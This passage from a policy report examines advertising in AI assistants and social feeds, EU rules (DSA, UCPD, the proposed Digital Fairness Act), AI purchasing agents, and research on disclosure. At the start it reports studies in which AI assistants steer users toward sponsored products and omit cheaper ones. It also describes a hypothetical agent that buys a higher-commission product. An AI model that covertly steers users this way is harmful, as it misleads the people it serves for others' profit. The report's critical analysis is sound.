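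Users could largely undo the steering by asking for a table in a request of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The most effective such request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for the open-source models, and to zero for the two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because it puts the prices side by side. But it can't show a cheaper flight that the assistant has left out, and it may work less well against a preference the model learned in training.

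People also have to suspect something before they ask for a table. *LLMAdBench* cites research in which users often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in chatbot answers and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed advertising. They may have preferred them because an answer that names a product can be more useful than general advice. Even so, a company can't rely on users' ratings to reveal a problem, and if it trains its model to produce highly rated answers, it may reward hidden advertising.

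*AdSteer* (2026), a paper on advertising within generated answers, uses a model to predict whether users would notice the links attached to products and click on them. This is a poor test of disclosure, because Anna could notice a link to cooker B and click on it without realising that anyone had paid. NaiAD, a collection of 58,999 answers containing advertisements, which *LLMAdBench* also describes, is more useful. It scores an answer's value to the user separately from its commercial value, so researchers can look for cases where one rises as the other falls.

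People say they dislike the idea of advertising in AI assistants' answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, of whom 31 called it unacceptable and two called it acceptable. More than a third of the responses mentioned trust and objectivity. One person worried about ads because "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice their existence".

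OpenAI, by contrast, reported in March 2026 that its advertisements had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that people seldom dismissed them. Both results could be right, because the survey was tiny and took place before ChatGPT had advertisements, and OpenAI keeps its advertisements out of the answers. But OpenAI did not say what its metrics were, and people may not bother to dismiss advertisements they ignore.

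Measures of trust also can't show whether advertising changes what people choose. The design of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) would be a better model for testing that. Participants choose a book in one of three ways: through a search that ranks sponsored books higher, through a chatbot that lists them first but describes them neutrally, or through a chatbot told to promote them. Comparing the two chatbots separates the effect of persuasive wording from that of position. A second experiment compares a chatbot that carries a warning and "Sponsored" labels with one told to hide its persuasion. Participants can also give up their book for $1, which tests whether they value what they chose.

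### Which EU rules apply to an assistant

An assistant's answer fits the DSA's definition of an online platform poorly, because the company's own model writes it and usually only one person sees it. The advertisements fit better, since advertisers supply them and the company shows them to many people. A regulator could therefore argue that at least the advertising part of the service is a platform. The company could reply that the DSA excludes minor features of another service, but this becomes harder to argue as advertising income grows.

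An assistant that looks things up on the web might instead count as a search engine, which the DSA defines as a service that searches, in principle, all websites in response to a query and returns results in any format. Oddly, the duties to label advertisements and explain the main parameters would then not apply to it, because they cover only platforms.

| Status of the assistant | Label advertisements (DSA) | Explain main parameters (DSA) | Option without profiling and advertisement archive (DSA) | Avoid misleading consumers (UCPD) |
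|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online platform | Yes, unless small | Yes, unless small | If very large | Yes |
| Search engine | No | No | If very large | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No | Yes |

The UCPD applies in all three cases because it covers any business that targets consumers in the EU. The European Commission's proposed replacement, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), calls the UCPD a "general safety net".

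The UCPD's ban on hidden payment in search results may also fit assistants better than feeds, because Anna's question is clearly a query. It is less clear that a paragraph of advice counts as "search results", or that praise counts as a "higher ranking". The directive's broad definition of ranking would support applying the ban if payment put cooker B first. If payment only made the description of B more flattering, an authority would probably have to rely on the general rules against misleading consumers.

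### Agents that buy things

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can make purchases as well as give advice. Suppose Anna tells an agent to buy a rice cooker for under €100. One cooker costs €95 and its seller pays the agent's provider a 10% commission, while an equally good one costs €70 and earns the provider 2%. The provider earns €8.10 more if the agent buys the first cooker, and Anna pays €25 more. She may never see the cheaper one, because she used an agent to avoid comparing products herself.

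The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has considered a similar case where an agent monitors prices, negotiates, switches providers and makes purchases. The law firm Ashurst reports that the authority lists hidden incentives among the risks and mandatory confirmation among the safeguards. Confirmation alone would do little to protect Anna, because a €95 cooker is within her budget and she has no reason to reject it.

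Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, argued in 2025 that the planned Digital Fairness Act should explicitly cover AI purchasing agents. He mainly wanted to adapt existing consumer law to transactions carried out by machines (Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*). Leaving agents out would also create legal uncertainty for the companies that build them, according to MLex's summary, *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025).

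The Commission included agents in its proposal of 11 November 2026. Busch welcomed this in a statement for *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) and said that neither the DSA nor the EU's AI Act regulates purchasing agents.

Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the main provision, Article 26, covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention, whether a shop or an independent company provides it. When consumers first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the rules would still apply if the user approved every purchase, and might cover simple rule-based shopping tools.

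Under Article 26(4)(b), the agent must disclose any payment the provider receives for proposing a contract, or any conflict of interest involving the seller, and get the consumer's confirmation. This applies even if the consumer has chosen to let the agent buy without asking. Anna would therefore learn about the commission before the agent bought the €95 cooker. The rule is broader than the DSA's definition of an advertisement because it covers conflicts of interest even without a payment. Unlike a notice in a platform's terms, the disclosure is also tied to a particular purchase.

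The rule would also give providers a commercial reason to refuse commissions because, as Legal 500 points out, an agent funded by subscriptions could buy things on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask the user before each purchase. But if most agents took commissions, users might get so many requests that they approved them without reading. Anna could also approve the €95 cooker without finding out that the €70 one exists.

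Article 26 leaves out financial services, although a commission on a loan or an insurance policy could cost a consumer far more than one on a rice cooker. It is also unclear how the conflict-of-interest rule would apply to a shop's own assistant, since the shop always has an interest in selling its goods. If that interest counts as a conflict, the assistant could never complete a purchase without confirmation.

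A chatbot that can only give advice would fall outside Article 26 because it can't conclude a contract. The proposal's general ban on deceptive and manipulative design would still apply, since it covers every business with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). But if the chatbot recommended the €95 cooker and Anna bought it herself, Article 26 would not require anyone to tell her about the commission.

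## Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure can be enough when a short label gives users the information they need, as with a formal advertisement or a paid review. It is much weaker for paid ranking, because even an honest notice can't show whether payment changed a particular item's position. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would tighten the rules on influencers' labels but seems to change little for paid ranking in feeds. Stronger remedies could do more, but several would work only if someone first identified the commercial posts.

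### The case for disclosure

A label leaves the choice with the user. Someone who needs a face serum may be glad to hear about one from a paid presenter, and a ban would prevent that. Fabian Hutmacher, a psychologist at the University of Würzburg, similarly says in *Geplante EU-Regeln für gerechte digitale Märkte* (Hutmacher, Naderer and colleagues, 2026) that personalisation can help people cope with too much information, as long as they can see which criteria shape their feed and can change or refuse them.

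Labels are also inexpensive and, unlike a ban on paid ranking, they allow advertising that benefits users. A recommender system has no listening history for a new band, so paying for the first few thousand plays may be the band's only way to find an audience. A ban would hurt that band as well as the sellers of bad products, and it would make it easier for established names to keep their places.

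Disclosure can also work when few users read it. If a shop writes that commission has little effect on its ranking, a regulator can check this claim against the shop's data, and it is usually easier to prove a statement false than a ranking unfair. Giving regulators claims to check may be the most realistic purpose of the explanations that the DSA requires, since platforms can put them in their terms and conditions, where few users will look.

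### Few people read the terms

Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software companies' websites for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). They found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

The researchers were testing whether a few careful readers can discipline a company on everyone's behalf. Suppose a shopping app has a million users and earns €40 a year from each, €3 of it from paid ranking. Honest disclosure would make paid ranking unprofitable only if it drove away more than 75,000 users. If two in every 1,000 users read the notice, only 2,000 people would see it. Even if they all left, the app would lose €80,000 a year, far less than the €3 million it makes from paid ranking.

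Labels on the items themselves reach far more people, but in the UK advertising regulator's test, even the best labels raised recognition of influencer advertisements by only about 8 percentage points.

People who open the terms may find only a phrase such as "commercial considerations". In *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018), Julia Stoyanovich and colleagues proposed a label that would list the main factors in a ranking in a standard format. A shop using one might have to write "predicted purchases 70%, reviews 22%, commission 8%". Figures like these make it much harder to be vague, though even an 8% weight on commission could decide the top few places.

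### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make an adviser more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined it more closely. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones. They told only some guessers when an adviser stood to gain from a high guess.

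The advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the increase. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, so the advisers earned more when the conflict was disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel less guilty about it once the other person has been warned.

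Later experiments had mixed results. The same three researchers found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found no effect in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013). In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid the conflict, and the prospect of disclosure led more of them to do so.

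These results apply more readily to creators than to recommender systems. A presenter who must use the "Paid partnership" tag might feel free to praise the product more warmly, or she might turn down the deal to avoid the tag. Guilt doesn't affect a recommender system, but a shop that expected people to skip labelled products could rank them even higher to compensate.

The 2011 paper also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. This suggests that, on a shopping feed, a button showing the same products ranked without regard to payment would be a more useful disclosure than a notice.

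### Transparency without change

Budzinski and Karg argue that the DSA's transparency rules leave distortions in place even when platforms follow them. Their answer to whether the DSA solves the problem of self-preferencing is "a clear no", and they warn that its transparency rules may remain a "paper tiger".

Budzinski and Karg argue that few people will study ranking criteria before choosing a song or a box of washing powder, and that a pop-up forcing them to may only annoy them, as cookie banners do. Users who understand a ranking and dislike it may still find it too hard to switch services. Users also can't detect a platform-wide bias from a list of criteria, because each of them sees a different ranking. Budzinski and Karg therefore welcome the DSA's provision for researchers to obtain data. They are less sure about the option without profiling, which would probably show everyone the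 same popular items, reducing the variety that users see as a group.

One reply is that users need a choice of recommender systems more than an explanation of one. In 2020, a group led by the Stanford political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", third-party software that would filter or rank a platform's content. Someone could keep using a shopping app but let a consumer organisation's software rank the products. A 2021 amendment to the DSA would have required very large platforms to allow this, but lawmakers left it out of the final text.

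Third-party ranking could stop a shop from moving products up the list because they earn it more commission, which no notice can do. But the outside company would need an income. If it charged users €2 a month, people with little money might stay with the biased ranking, and if it took commission from sellers, the original problem would return. The company also couldn't recommend a rice cooker that the shop had kept out of the pool of candidates.

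### What the Digital Fairness Act would change for influencers

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) with a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country instead of through 27 sets of national rules. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the main reason for the switch is enforcement, because the Commission can enforce rules itself only if they apply directly. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. National authorities would presumably still handle most cases against individual influencers.

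Article 11 would require influencers to disclose the commercial intent of each post with the term "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", so thanking the brand would no longer be enough. They would also have to use the declaration tool that the DSA requires platforms to provide. About 38% of influencers in the Commission's check did not use platforms' labels, according to Net Influencer's *Inside the EU coming crackdown on influencer marketing*. Wider use of the tool would also make the largest platforms' advertisement archives more complete.

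Brands would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they use comply. This may be the most useful change, because a brand knows whom it has paid, which a platform often doesn't, and an authority can pursue one brand more easily than hundreds of creators.

The wording could still cause trouble. The two permitted terms are "advertisement" and "commercial collaboration", but TikTok's tool adds "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content", so either TikTok would have to change its tags or creators would have to add the right words themselves. Creators who want to play down a sponsor will probably prefer "commercial collaboration" because it sounds milder. The definition of influencer marketing covers promotion "in exchange for payment", which may lead to disputes over whether free serum and hotel stays count.

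None of this will happen soon, because the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

### What it would change for paid ranking

The European Commission says in the explanatory memorandum that its proposal carries over the UCPD's rules on misleading practices and its list of banned practices. The subjects it names for the new rules are dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure users), influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, practices that maximise spending, addictive design, prices and contracts. They do not include paid ranking. If point 11a moves into the regulation unchanged, the specific ban on hidden payment will still cover only search results.

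Other parts of the proposal might help a regulator. Misleading omissions are unlawful only if they are likely to affect a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would expressly count as one. An authority could then challenge hidden paid ranking in a music or video feed by showing that the omission was likely to keep people listening or watching, even if it couldn't show that anyone was likely to buy something as a result.

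Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A row headed "Recommended for you" might break that rule if the shop ranked the products mainly by commission, though the shop could reply that the rule covers buttons and menus, not the order of products.

The Commission could also add practices to a new blacklist of deceptive designs without another law. Sibony and colleagues regret that this power doesn't extend to the rest of the blacklist, so the Commission presumably couldn't widen point 11a from searches to feeds. This would leave an odd gap, because an AI agent would have to disclose a seller's commission before buying a rice cooker, but a feed that recommended the same cooker for the same commission would face no equally specific rule.

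### Is existing law enough?

Apple, Google and TikTok all told the Commission's consultation that EU law already addresses the harms in question (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). When the proposal came out, the technology trade association CCIA complained of duplication (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). The German industry association Bitkom (2026) criticised the extra bureaucracy and called for better enforcement of existing laws.

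The industry has a point about influencers. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a law firm's guide, explains that the UCPD already bans hidden advertising in influencers' posts. Creators who ignore that rule may ignore a second one. But the DFA would also let the Commission impose fines and hold brands responsible for the posts they pay for, which existing law doesn't do as clearly. Goutbeek argues that enforcement is slow because authorities must prove in each case that a practice was manipulative or harmful enough, and he wants bans instead of general principles. The industry's argument is much weaker for paid ranking in feeds, where EU consumer law has no specific rule to enforce.

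Digital rights groups criticise the proposal from the other side. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign organisation European Digital Rights (EDRi), welcomes much of it in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but objects that it leaves too much to users. Her main example is addictive design, where companies would largely have to let users turn features off. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. She fears a repeat of cookie banners. Ströbele Romero (2026) has a similar worry about one of the rules in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*.

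Domínguez de Olazábal's objection partly applies to advertising labels, although she isn't writing about them. With labels, every user has to notice the label, interpret it and resist the message, post after post, whereas a platform could change its ranking once for everybody. EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* calls for fairness "by design and by default" as a legal requirement. The DSA Observatory (2026) wants the law to treat exploiting "digital asymmetry", a company's advantage over its users, as a breach of professional duty. Under that test, a notice might not excuse a shop that steered people towards worse products.

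### Comparing stronger remedies

Few of the groups in this table have taken a public position on every remedy, so the last column is partly a guess based on who would lose money or freedom.

| Remedy | What it would fix | Main cost or weakness | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define advertising by its commercial purpose | Creator-paid posts that escape the advertising rules | Covers almost everything in a shop | Platforms and creators |
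| Make platforms look for missing labels | Undeclared promotions | Wrongly flags honest posts | Platforms and honest reviewers |
| Separate paid from organic ranking | Payment hidden in organic scores | Lost income and possibly higher fees | Platforms that sell boosts and some sellers that buy them |
| Behavioural audits | False or incomplete disclosures | Finds problems but doesn't correct them | Platforms that restrict access to data |
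| Ban targeted promotions to minors | Persuasion that labels fail to stop | Requires platforms to know users' ages and spot promotions | Platforms and brands with young audiences |

Lawmakers could extend the DSA's advertising rules to all "commercial communications", its broader term for the posts creators can declare. The ban on profiling minors would then cover the serum video. The change would do little in a shopping feed, where every listing promotes a product, because a rice cooker whose seller had paid for its place would carry the same label as all the others.

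Fifteen advocacy groups called in July for a duty on platforms to label influencer marketing clearly, with independent oversight, according to MLex's *EU online commerce law must force clear labeling of influencer marketing* (2026). But unlabelled promotions are hard to identify accurately. The software in the Twitter study caught about 89% of advertisements and wrongly flagged about 8% of ordinary posts. If 116 of every 1,000 unlabelled videos are promotions, as the TikTok audit estimated, software with the same error rates would correctly flag about 103 and wrongly flag about 72, so roughly four in ten flags would be wrong.

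Automatic labels would wrongly mark many honest reviews as paid. Asking users "Did anyone pay or reward you for this post?" would do less harm, and a false answer could later serve as evidence. A strict duty to search for promotions might also conflict with the DSA's ban on general monitoring obligations.

Under a separate-rankings rule, a shop could still sell places, but only in labelled slots, and payment could not affect the organic order. This deals with paid ranking more directly than any notice. To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to check for more than commissions, since a shop could rank by profit margin and get much the same result. A shop that lost the income might also charge sellers or users more. In a note for the OECD, the Danish competition authority argues that the case for intervention is probably stronger when businesses see a platform as unavoidable. Limiting the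 rule to such platforms would spare small apps, which sellers could more easily leave if they disliked the terms.

Behavioural audits test what a feed does instead of what the company says about it. To estimate the labelled share of creator and brand promotions to within three percentage points, an auditor would need a random sample of about 1,070 of them. Such promotions made up about 11% of the videos in the TikTok audit, so the auditor would have to collect about 9,400 videos, about a third more than the 7,095 in that audit. The number would be higher in practice, because videos in the same account's feed tend to resemble each other. The auditor would also need brands' payment records to know which posts were paid.

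Access may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Budzinski and Karg note that platforms have worked hard to stop researchers from comparing results from large numbers of users.

The best argument for bans that protect minors is that a label may not be enough. Osborne Clarke warns that minors in particular can mistake even a labelled post for a personal recommendation. The DFA would stop influencers from directly urging minors to buy things or to pester their parents. It would also extend the DSA's ban on profiling minors for advertisements beyond online platforms, but it exempts platforms already covered by that ban. TikTok would therefore seem to remain under the DSA's narrow definition of an advertisement, and could still choose which creators' serum promotions to show a 16-year-old based on their interests.

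Domínguez de Olazábal would look beyond age, because exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can make adults vulnerable too. Even a ban limited to minors would be hard to apply. The DFA's version covers only cases where a company knows "with reasonable certainty" that someone is a minor, and it doesn't require companies to process more personal data to find out. A ban on creators' promotions would also require platforms to know which videos were promotions, and they would still rely largely on creators to declare them.
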